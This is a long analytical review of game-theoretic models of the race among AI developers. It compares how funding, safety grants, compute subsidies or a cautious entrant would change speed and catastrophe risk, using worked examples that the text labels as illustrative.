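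They find that more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Extra resources can lower the probability of doom when the number of firms is below a critical level, but raise it when the number is above that level. Once there are more firms than that, each can also expect to lose from AGI, yet all of them keep racing. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where she teaches, Dziuda explains that doom would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

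A small example shows why the effect changes direction. Its equations and numbers are an illustration, and not the ones that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use. Each of N firms has resources R and spends a share x of them on speed and the rest on safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of Rx per year. The first firm to get there causes doom with probability x, and otherwise wins a prize worth 1. Doom costs every firm 1. Firms discount the future at a rate r. If each of the others spends a share y on speed, a firm's expected payoff is

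$$U = \frac{x(1-2x)-(N-1)y^2}{r/R + x + (N-1)y}$$

and its best choice turns out to be

$$x = \frac{1-U}{4}$$

A firm that expects to gain from the race spends less on speed than one that expects to lose, because it has that gain to protect.

Extra resources bring the end of the race nearer. With two firms, each has a good chance of winning, so an earlier end raises U and both become safer. With eight firms, each has only a one-in-eight chance of the prize but suffers the full harm of any doom, so an earlier end makes U more negative and all eight spend more on speed.

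The table assumes a discount rate of 5% a year. At first, a firm that spent everything on speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI. Then every firm gets ten times the resources.

| Firms | Average years to AGI | With ten times the resources | Probability of doom | With ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 4.7 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

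The example matches the published results only in the direction of its effects, because their sizes depend on the invented numbers. The critical number of developers is three in this example and 2 + 1/L in general, where L is a firm's loss from doom divided by the value of the prize. The eight developers that the OECD counts at the frontier would be below the critical number only if a firm's loss from doom were less than a sixth of the prize's value.

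Dziuda recommends policies that "limit the number of competitors and then offer support", so that the remaining firms can afford both safety and speed. A government might be able to limit the number of competitors, but a foundation can only offer support. If the field is already crowded, general support for the industry is likely to make matters worse.

### More money for one firm

A foundation would probably fund one developer rather than all of them, and in the same example this works better. Suppose only one of the eight firms gets ten times the resources. If the other seven don't react, the funded firm cuts its spending on speed from 28% of its resources to 22%. Its chance of winning rises from one in eight to about one in two, so it has more to lose from doom. The probability of doom falls from 28% to 25%, although AGI arrives after about five years instead of nine.

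This holds for any number of firms in the example, because extra resources always improve the position of the only firm that receives them. But the recipient becomes safer only because it expects to win, so a grant that leaves it far behind the others would do little to make it safer.

The example also lets each firm choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as a static race with market structure added. Firms in a static race can't watch each other and adjust, so the example doesn't show whether a recipient would keep to its safer plan once a competitor pulled ahead.

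### Paying for safety work

Unrestricted money lets the developer choose how much safety work to do. A funder or regulator might instead require more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much danger would remain if every developer did more safety work.

In Gan's model, three companies run their own chips and data centres. Each uses 50% of its computing power (compute) for research into stronger AI, 5% for safety research, and the rest for serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. With compute divided this way, the period lasts 18 months.

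Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period. It rises with the square root of the compute a company puts into research, and more capable models also speed up further research. Meanwhile safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous:

$$\text{hazard per month} = \left[h(F)+k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. The second danger grows with the pace of progress. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at each later capability level to 36% of what it would have been.

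Adding up the monthly hazards over the whole period, and averaging over the companies, gives a total H. The probability of getting through without a catastrophe is e^(−H), and a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three. A company that finishes after T months and wins the prize with probability p therefore expects

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(\text{value of the company} + p\times\text{prize})$$

The prize is worth three times as much as the rest of the company. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee it. A company that is a year ahead of two competitors who are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

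Suppose one company considers finishing a month later. The delay would reduce its expected payoff by about 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through lower odds of winning the prize. The company accepts the delay only if the extra safety knowledge raises its chance of survival by at least 2.75%. Better safety work can make a delay less likely to meet that threshold, because it leaves less danger for the delay to remove. The companies then speed up until another month's delay would again raise the chance of survival by 2.75%, or until they run out of compute.

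Gan tests two kinds of improvement. The first requires every company to put more compute into safety. The second makes the same amount of safety research more productive.

| Change for all three companies | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share they choose | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% of compute for safety | 65% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% of compute for safety | 46% | 75% | 53.6% |
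| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Safety research twice as productive | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The 65% and 46% in the second column were calculated from Gan's equations, and the other figures are Gan's own. When safety research becomes more productive, faster racing offsets between 26% and 34% of the gain. The offset is about 26% when companies put a quarter of their compute into safety.

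Gan stresses how much risk remains, since the probability of catastrophe would be only 4.1% with the same 25% safety share and a common rule on research. But a funder who can't impose that rule should compare 53.6% with 75%. On that comparison, supporting safety work is worthwhile, because roughly three quarters of its direct benefit remains despite the faster race.

Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside audits but didn't agree to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord may lower the risk by increasing safety work but won't slow the race.

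### How far to trust these figures

The figures come from an illustrative calibration by one author, Gan, who says they describe a scenario rather than estimate the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed several other inputs and chose the contest's strength so that companies would spend 50% on research. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no contest strength would produce that share.

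Gan's model probably exaggerates the extra racing because it leaves revenue from customers out of companies' payoffs. When companies put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into research, they have none left for customers, but the lost revenue doesn't lower their payoff. A real company that had to pay for its data centres would presumably give up less of its business to speed up.

For the same reason, Gan can't let companies choose how much safety work to do. They would move compute from customers to safety. The model therefore predicts what happens after someone has guaranteed the safety work, not whether a company would do that work if a funder gave it money.

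Better safety research can even slow the race if its productivity starts low enough. When Gan makes it only three quarters as productive as in the main case, companies put 95% of their compute into research and the risk is 89%. Restoring the original productivity would lower the risk to 81% even if companies kept research at 95%. But they also cut research to 50%, which lowers the risk further, to 75%. A company gains little from a delay if its safety researchers would learn nothing useful in the extra time, or if they have already removed most of the danger. Companies have the most reason to wait when they are between these two extremes.

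Timing may matter too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two evenly matched firms both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, but they race once the gap is larger. If real companies behave this way, money for safety research does the most good before the gap grows that large.

### Cheaper compute

A funder could also help developers by making compute cheaper, for instance through a public data centre or a subsidy for renting chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when this makes a race safer. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer with twice the performance of its competitor is twice as likely to win the race. A disaster harms every developer.

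Performance grows as X_p^β, where X_p is the compute that a developer devotes to it. The odds that it avoids a disaster are proportional to

$$\frac{X_s^{\alpha}}{(\text{performance})^{\theta}} \quad\text{or}\quad X_s^{\alpha}\,X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

where X_s is the compute it devotes to safety. The exponents α and β say how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ says how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. When θ is large, safety costs a developer a lot of performance, which people in the field call a safety tax or alignment tax. It can also be negative. Hardly anybody would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed often, so a carmaker may find that safety and performance go together.

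If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so they improve only if θ is less than α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold for a race between identical developers. Cheaper compute for everyone lowers the risk when θ is below α/β, and more expensive compute lowers it when θ is above. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is θ = 1.

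They cite some evidence that safety on certain tests improves steadily with compute, but they don't estimate θ for real systems, so a funder can't tell from their model whether a general subsidy would help. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for pessimism. It describes developers in the United States and China as cutting safety work to gain speed because they fear that coming second would be ruinous.

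### Which developer should get the discount?

A large enough compute discount for a single developer can make the probability of a disaster arbitrarily small. The recipient gets so far ahead that its rivals practically can't compete, and it can then spend its discounted compute on safety. Funding in the network simulations never gave a hub such a lead.

Unless θ is low, however, a modest discount for one developer raises the risk, and only a much bigger one lowers it. Jensen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about moderate subsidies from extreme ones. Even the result for extreme subsidies depends on developers caring only about winning. If they also value a more powerful system for its own sake, the recipient might keep pushing for performance after its competitors have dropped out.

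For moderate discounts, the comparison is between two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute. The developer that receives the discount pays half the normal price.

- When θ is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is best, because a bigger lead relieves it of some of the pressure to cut corners.
- When θ is very high, it is best to subsidise neither.
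- When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the more productive one is worse than helping the other, which would otherwise fall further behind and neglect safety.

Caution is an unreliable guide to which developer to help. Jensen and colleagues first define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, the cautious developer is the better recipient when its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy. When it is only somewhat more cautious than its competitor, the same money may do more good if given to the competitor. If every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in caution isn't enough to determine which one to help.

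A cautious developer can also be defined as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under this definition, it is better in many cases to subsidise the less cautious developer. A lead changes that developer's behaviour more, because it cuts corners when it falls behind and the cautious one mostly doesn't.

This is awkward for a foundation that wants to back the most careful of the leading companies, since they may differ only moderately in how careful they are. But all the developers in the model want to win, and they value safety only because a disaster would reduce the value of winning or harm them in some other way. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. A funder should therefore find out what a company would give up for safety, because the company's stated beliefs about the danger may not show this.

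Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically for many combinations of values and kept the claims that held in all of them, so these findings are not mathematically proven.

### Cash, safety grants and compute in practice

Unrestricted cash changes what a developer does only if the developer is short of money. Developers in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have limited resources, so extra money affects their choices. Those in the model of Jensen and colleagues can already buy as much compute as they think worthwhile, so a cash gift would not change their choices. A discount on compute would, because it makes each further unit cheaper. Similarly, a foundation's money would make little difference to a company that can raise billions from investors, but it might affect what a small company can build.

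A grant for safety work can turn into unrestricted money if the developer already pays for such work. Take a developer that uses 10 units of compute for safety and 50 for performance, and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A funder gives it 10 more units. With α and β at 0.5, the formula above gives:

| What happens to the 10 extra units | Risk if θ = 0.5 | Risk if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra units | 10% | 10% |
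| The developer divides them as before | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| All of them add to its safety work | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Suppose the funder requires its 10 units to be spent on safety. The developer can comply by counting them as its safety budget, adding 1.7 units of its own, and putting its other 58.3 units into performance, which gives exactly the same result as having no condition. To get the result in the last row, the funder has to require 20 units of safety work in total, so it needs to know how much safety work the developer was doing before.

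A funder also needs to know what counts as safety work. Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama want governments to use tax policy to encourage safer AI. In their abstract (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025), they criticize tiny safety budgets and "safety-washing", meaning safety efforts that are mostly for show. A tax break or grant for safety would give companies one more reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research.

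A funder can avoid part of this problem by paying independent researchers to develop and publish better safety methods, because no developer can then move the money into its own research budget. Developers may still race faster once they have the methods, as they do in Gan's model when safety research becomes more productive.

Subsidised compute is the hardest form of help to control, because the same chips can run a safety test or train a stronger model. Jensen and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the funder knows everything about the developer's beliefs and abilities. They suggest that future work study contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount.

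A later paper, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), proposes charging companies for the extra speed instead. A middleman would arrange for companies to share compute and data, and charge them fees that add up to the cost of the additional catastrophe risk from faster progress. Such fees are called Pigouvian because they make people pay for the harm they cause to others. A company that bypassed the middleman would lose access to future deals. The fee depends on an estimate of how much danger the sharing adds, so if the middleman set it too low, the scheme would subsidise faster progress.

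## Do rivals slow down when a cautious developer gains ground?

In some models, rivals slow down when a cautious developer gains ground, but usually not by much, and a small lead can make them take more risk. Most of the benefit comes from the cautious developer winning in place of an unsafe one. Outside help can also make the race closer, so that a developer that was comfortably ahead cuts its precautions to stay there.

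The network simulations couldn't test either effect, because speeding up one developer took no prize away from its neighbours. In other models of the race, one developer's progress can take away another's chance of winning.

### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

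A team's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster, 1 if its own AI works, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Competing is worthwhile for it whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to

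$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

at which point the second team gives up. (If the gap is larger than e, the leader can afford complete safety.) With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.1 means 90%. The second team never builds anything, but the threat that it might is enough to make the leader careless.

More teams make this worse because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Adding teams also raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely suffers from its own lack of precautions and has less reason to take them.

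The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, this can outweigh the extra competition. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

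The finding that information is dangerous also has limits. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing capabilities gives competitors less reason to compete if they turn out to be far apart, but may make them race harder if they turn out to be close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins, so their warning about information may be too strong for races in which the runner-up still has a chance.

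A funder can't easily avoid giving information to a developer's rivals. When a developer receives a large public grant, its rivals learn that someone thinks it is a serious contender, and roughly how much faster it is about to become.

### How much help is enough?

The same formulas show what happens if an outsider speeds up the second team, although Armstrong and colleagues do not work out this case. For example, the gap could be 0.3 and the enmity 1, with the other teams too far behind to matter.

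| Capability added to the second team | Who leads | New gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.2 | The original leader | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | Nobody | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | The helped team | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.8 | The helped team | 0.5 | 50% |

Help for the trailing team makes the race safer only if it is more than twice the original gap, because anything less leaves the two teams closer together than they were. If the outsider had added 0.2 to the leader instead, the risk would have fallen immediately to 50%.

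The second team in this example is free to cut corners. Now suppose it has committed to complete safety and has one rival that has not. While the careful team is behind, it puts no pressure on the rival, which can also be completely safe and still win. But if the careful team leads by Δ, the rival can still win by lowering its safety to just under 1 − Δ. The rival's expected payoff is then about 1 − Δ, compared with 1 − e if it lets the careful team win, so it takes the gamble whenever the lead is smaller than e.

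At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is therefore 10% when the careful team leads by 0.1 and 40% when it leads by 0.4. Once the lead passes 0.5, the rival gives up and the risk drops to zero. A funder who moves a careful developer from just behind to just in front would do harm here, and would have done better to give nothing or much more.

This result depends on there being only one free rival. If there are several, they endanger everyone by racing each other, and overtaking all of them might be worth some extra risk.

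### Races between states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the gap between rivals can change. Two states gain knowledge of a military technology in three steps. In each period, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the third step has mastered the technology and wins without any risk.

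They find that the effect of a laggard catching up depends mainly on enmity and on how capable the laggard already is:

- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology. Shared risk rises if it catches up.
- If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it is already cutting corners in the hope of an upset. Shared risk falls if it catches up.

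We can calculate the size of these effects from the values Stafford and colleagues use in their charts. Each period, a state has a 25% chance of gaining a step of knowledge, and deploying a weaker, better understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster. The table covers the race when the leader is on the second step and the laggard is on the first, and then when both are on the second.

| Enmity | Risk from deploying the most capable version | Overall risk with one state behind | Overall risk once they are level |
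|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 16.0% | 15.8% |

In the first row, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. The leader can wait until it has mastered the technology, and the laggard's version is too crude to be worth the risk. If outside help lets the laggard catch up, each state has reason to fear that the other will deploy first, so both deploy the weaker version at once and take more risk than before.

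In the second row, both states deploy the most capable version they have, whether or not they are level. Catching up reduces the risk, consistent with the general result, but only by a tiny amount with these values. The risk differs far more between the rows than within the second row, so a funder would gain much more by reducing hostility than by adjusting the gap.

The third row shows that safety research can make a race more dangerous. Cutting the most capable version's risk from 22% to 15% raises the overall risk from 3.7% to 16%, because both states now find that version worth deploying immediately. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It doesn't happen at every level of risk, and further safety improvements eventually make the race safer. It is also less of a concern between bitter enemies, who are already taking the risks that better safety would tempt others to take.

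Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they count only the safest outcome when a race could have several. In a race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who fell behind took more risks, which weakly supports the idea that a frustrated laggard becomes less cautious.

In both models, all developers are equally willing to cut corners, so the models are a good guide to the effects of helping an ordinary developer that is behind, but a poor guide to the effects of helping one that won't cut corners.

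### What do rivals do when one company holds back?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines a developer that really is bound to caution. In Gan's model, described in the previous section, three companies each put 50% of their computing power into research and together face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan then fixes one company's share at a lower level and lets the other two respond.

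| Research share of the restrained company | Research share its rivals choose | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The three companies would choose the share in the first row if they could bind each other to a common rule. When only one of them adopts that share, the others slow down, but the industry's risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under the common rule.

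Even that reduction comes mostly from the company that nearly stops research. Each company accounts for a third of the danger in this model, so nearly stopping removes almost a third of the cumulative hazard. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only the last four points.

The rivals' response can also go the other way. When the companies start out equal and one slows down slightly, Gan shows that the others slow down too only if

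$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

where Π is the prize, B is what a company is worth without it, and N is the number of companies. The right-hand side is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. With two companies, any prize at all makes the rival slow down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the rest of the company, and with four more than eight times. For the eight companies that the OECD counts at the frontier, it would have to be worth more than 48 times as much.

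When a rival holds back, a company's chance of winning rises, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But its better position also changes how much a further month's head start would help. A head start adds most to a company's chance of winning when that chance is near one half, and very little when the company is almost sure to win or lose. In a field of two, a company already has a one-half chance, so a better position makes speed less useful. In a field of four or more, a better position brings the company closer to one half and makes speed more useful. The added reason for care then outweighs the added benefit of speed only if the prize is very large.

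### What do they do when it pulls ahead?

Gan doesn't test what happens when the cautious company gains ground, but the same reasoning applies. If the prize is three times the value of the rest of the company, as in Gan's main case, a company has the strongest incentive to race when it has a one-in-three chance of winning. The further its chance moves from one in three, in either direction, the more it slows down.

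| Companies | Chance of winning when level | If the cautious company falls slightly behind, rivals | If it gains slightly, rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One half | Slow down | Speed up |
| 3 | One third | Barely change | Barely change |
| 4 | One quarter | Speed up | Slow down |

Moderate help for the cautious company therefore intensifies a two-company race. With Gan's value for how much a head start matters, the rival's incentive to race grows until the cautious company is about nine months ahead. It falls below its starting level only once the lead passes about 18 months, which is as long as the whole period of rapid progress in the main case.

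The outlook is better with three companies, because the two rivals do slow down if the cautious one gets a full year ahead. Their incentive to race weakens enough that they cut their research from 50% to roughly 40%. With four or more companies, rivals' incentive to race weakens as soon as the cautious one moves ahead. But Gan finds that four companies would already be putting all the computing power they can into research, so a slightly weaker incentive may not change what they do.

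The size of the lead therefore matters in this model, as it did in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although the two work quite differently. In both, a modest lead over a single rival is the worst point at which to stop helping the cautious developer.

An outsider could also avoid giving any company a lead by sharing new knowledge with all of them at once. Gan considers an ideal case in which all companies immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable, and finds that they slow down to the pace of the common rule because none can get ahead by hurrying. Evenly matched companies race hard only if one of them can still pull ahead. Real publication falls well short of this ideal, because companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

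### A cautious entrant is not one more racer

An outsider could start a new company instead of helping an existing one, but Gan's figures suggest that this would increase the risk of catastrophe. The risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four, while the share of computing power used for research rises from 11% to 50% and then to the maximum of 95%. Gan spreads the same total hazard over more companies in these figures, so the whole increase in risk comes from harder racing. If each company instead brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as companies join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

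Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race more dangerous, but that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris describes such an entrant as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. It would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The school says Switzerland is working on something similar. The researchers expect a private firm that credibly commits to caution to have a similar influence on its competitors.

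In the invented example from the previous section, each firm spends a share of its resources on speed, and if it wins, it causes doom with a probability equal to that share. Suppose one developer is committed to spending only 10% on speed, while the others choose their own shares. There are eight others if this developer is a new entrant, or seven if it is one of the original eight.

| Change to a race of eight free firms | Spending on speed by each free firm | Chance that the bound developer wins | Probability of doom |
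|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | – | 28.4% |
| One more free firm | 28.8% | – | 28.8% |
| A bound entrant of ordinary size | 28.3% | 4% | 27.6% |
| A bound entrant with ten times the resources | 28.1% | 31% | 22.5% |
| One existing firm becomes bound | 27.9% | 5% | 27.0% |
| One existing firm becomes bound and gets ten times the resources | 27.8% | 34% | 21.7% |

The free firms hardly react to any of this. A cautious entrant makes the race safer because it sometimes wins, but one of ordinary size seldom does. The best argument for acceleration in any of these models is that caution by itself keeps a developer from winning, so a cautious developer needs a great deal of outside help before its caution makes much difference. The drawback is that a large entrant also brings AGI forward, from about nine years away to about six.

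Binding an existing firm works better than adding a new bound firm of the same size, because it also removes an unsafe competitor. The difference is small with eight firms but would be larger with fewer.

How careful the free firms are depends on what they expect from the race. With eight of them, each expects to lose about 13% of the value of the prize on average, but would lose only 10% if the bound entrant won. The entrant's presence therefore leaves them slightly better off, and because they have slightly more to protect, they become slightly more careful. If the entrant were less careful and spent 20% on speed, they would be worse off and would race a little harder.

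With only two free firms, each expects to gain from the race, and a bound entrant threatens that gain, so they raise their spending on speed from 23.9% to 24.1%. The total probability of doom still falls, to 21.7%, because the entrant wins some of the time. A public project could prevent this small reaction by sharing the benefits of winning. In the example, the two firms would become more careful if each received benefits worth at least a sixth of the prize whenever the project won safely.

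Unlike one more ordinary racer, a cautious entrant makes the outcome safer when it wins and doesn't cut its own precautions when others speed up. Both differences depend on its being bound to keep those precautions. If its government began to worry about losing, a public project would become a well-funded ninth free firm in the table.

### Which developer to help

The models' predictions differ most when the lead is small. Firms in the invented example choose once, before the race begins, so none can gamble on catching up with a cautious leader. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues, competitors see the gap and respond to it, which is closer to how AI companies behave when they watch each other's releases. The table therefore gives those two models more weight where the gap is small.

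| Who receives the help | Position afterwards | Bound to caution | Free to cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing developer | Behind | Little pressure on the leader; some benefit if it occasionally wins | Usually more dangerous, because the race tightens; slightly safer if enmity is high and it was already gambling |
| Existing developer | Ahead | Much safer with a long lead; a short lead may tempt a close rival to gamble | Safer if its lead is longer than the previous leader's |
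| New entrant | Behind | Slightly safer, because it seldom wins | More dangerous, because it is one more racer |
| New entrant | Ahead | Safer with a long lead, though powerful AI arrives sooner; a short lead carries the same danger as for an existing developer | Uncertain, because a long lead reduces the pressure on it but nothing keeps it careful |

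## How well must the funder know the risk of disaster?

A funder that counts only what developers earn has to know whether the risk of disaster is low or moderate, because the same help does harm in one case and good in the other. If it also counts the harm to everyone else, it needs only a much rougher estimate, since even a small risk justifies precautions if the disaster would be bad enough.

### What a wrong estimate costs

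Suppose a funder's help makes every developer safe in the early race with a speed advantage of 1.5. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance the risk is 0.1, a 40% chance it is 0.5, and a 20% chance it is 0.85. These odds are invented. The calculation uses the payoffs in *To Regulate or Not* but isn't a result from that paper.

| Risk | Funder's odds | Earnings per round without help | With help | Change |
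|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 67.5 | 50 | −17.5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 37.5 | 50 | +12.5 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When the risk of disaster is 0.85, copying makes the developers safe even without help, so the help doesn't make them any safer. The help also leaves each developer worse off by an average of 2 points a round, not counting what the funder spends.

A funder who worked from the average risk would get the wrong answer. The average is 0.41, which is inside the dilemma zone, and if the risk were known to be 0.41, help would gain each developer 5.75 points a round. With the risk uncertain, help instead has an expected loss of 2 points, and the difference comes entirely from the case where the risk is 0.85. If developers would otherwise stay unsafe in that case, as a handful of companies might, help gains 38.75 points there and the expected loss becomes a gain of 5.75. So the funder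 needs to know what developers would do without help as well as how dangerous the race is.

The funder can't tell whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.5 by watching the developers, because they skip precautions at both levels. But it doesn't need much more information. Suppose it pays for a study that reports whether the risk is low or moderate, and helps only if the study finds moderate risk. The funder breaks even if the study is right 58% of the time. If the study is right 80% of the time, the expected gain is 2.6 points a round, and a perfect study would raise it to 5.

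But good studies may come too late. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. The funder's choice of help could also make an error about the risk worse. If funding works at low risk and acceleration at high risk, as Cimpeanu and colleagues reported from single runs, funding is most effective where it leaves developers worse off.

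The expected loss disappears if powerful AI is a one-time prize. When points are counted per race, a safe developer earns 5,000. An unsafe developer with an unsafe competitor earns an average of 4,500 if the risk of disaster is 0.1 and 2,500 if it is 0.5. With the same odds as before, making everyone safe raises each developer's earnings by 1,200 points on average and doesn't lower them at either risk.

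### Who else pays for a disaster

In the race model, a disaster takes away the earnings of the developer that ran the risk and costs nobody else anything. Suppose instead that it also costs outsiders D points for each round of the race. Counting everyone, an unsafe developer with an unsafe competitor then produces 75(1 − p_r) − p_r D points a round on average, and a safe one with a safe competitor produces 50. Safety is collectively better when

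$$p_r > \frac{25}{75+D}$$

This formula is also an illustration based on the payoffs of Han and colleagues, not one of their results. Two unsafe developers finish in about 67 rounds, so if D is 175, outsiders lose about 11,700 points from one developer's disaster, slightly more than the prize of 10,000.

| D | Cost to outsiders of one developer's disaster | Safety is collectively better above |
|---|---|---|
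| 0 | Nothing | 0.33 |
| 25 | A sixth of the prize | 0.25 |
| 175 | 1.2 times the prize | 0.10 |
| 425 | 2.8 times the prize | 0.05 |
| 2,425 | 16 times the prize | 0.01 |

The claim that developers should skip precautions when the risk is low therefore depends on ignoring harm to outsiders. In the funder's example, each point of D adds 0.24 points to the expected benefit of help, so the help breaks even when D is about 8.3. This means that harm to outsiders equal to less than 6% of the prize is enough to change the answer.

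Developers don't bear D, so it doesn't affect what they do. Copying still leads them to skip precautions at risks up to 0.78, and if D is 175, the dilemma zone runs from 0.10 to 0.78. Help also costs more at the low end of that range. Keeping a developer safe takes more than 85 points a round at a risk of 0.1, compared with 25 at a risk of 0.5.

*To Regulate or Not* reports that its results don't change when competitors share the setback, equally or unequally. This is compatible with the formula because when one developer bears part of another's loss, the loss still comes out of their combined earnings. That total never included losses to customers or bystanders. The total does change if one developer's disaster wipes out both, because two unsafe developers then keep their gains only if neither has a disaster. In that case, if disasters strike independently, safety is collectively better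 above a risk of 0.18. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that some race models, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, do treat disasters as shared.

Outsiders may also gain from getting powerful AI sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but grants that earlier growth and cures for diseases are reasons to hurry. If unsafe development that goes well is worth an extra 25 points a round to outsiders, and D is 175, the boundary rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Speed would have to be worth a great deal to the public to raise the boundary back to a third.

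### The estimates in use

Li Gan lists several estimates of catastrophic risk in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*:

- Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues give medians of 5% to 10%, for outcomes as bad as human extinction.
- In 2022, the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave a 25% chance that AI with goals its makers didn't intend takes over by 2100.
- The AI Futures Project gives 75% for a catastrophe during the 18-month takeoff period described earlier.
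- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also gives 75%, for a takeoff period with almost no safety effort.

None of these numbers measures p_r, the probability that a developer who skips every precaution loses its gains. If the funder used them as p_r anyway, they would lead to opposite advice. The surveys and the Samotsvety forecast are below a third, where, in the race model, the funder should not help. A risk of 75% is in the upper part of the dilemma zone, where a temporary push is enough.

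The surveys and the Samotsvety forecast cover all possible futures, including those in which developers are careful or nobody builds such powerful AI. The risk should be higher if a developer builds it without precautions. For a similar reason, Gan treats 25% as a cautious lower figure for a race at full speed. The AI Futures Project's estimate comes closer to the risk without precautions because it assumes such a race, but in Gan's version of the scenario the companies still spend 5% of their computing power on safety.

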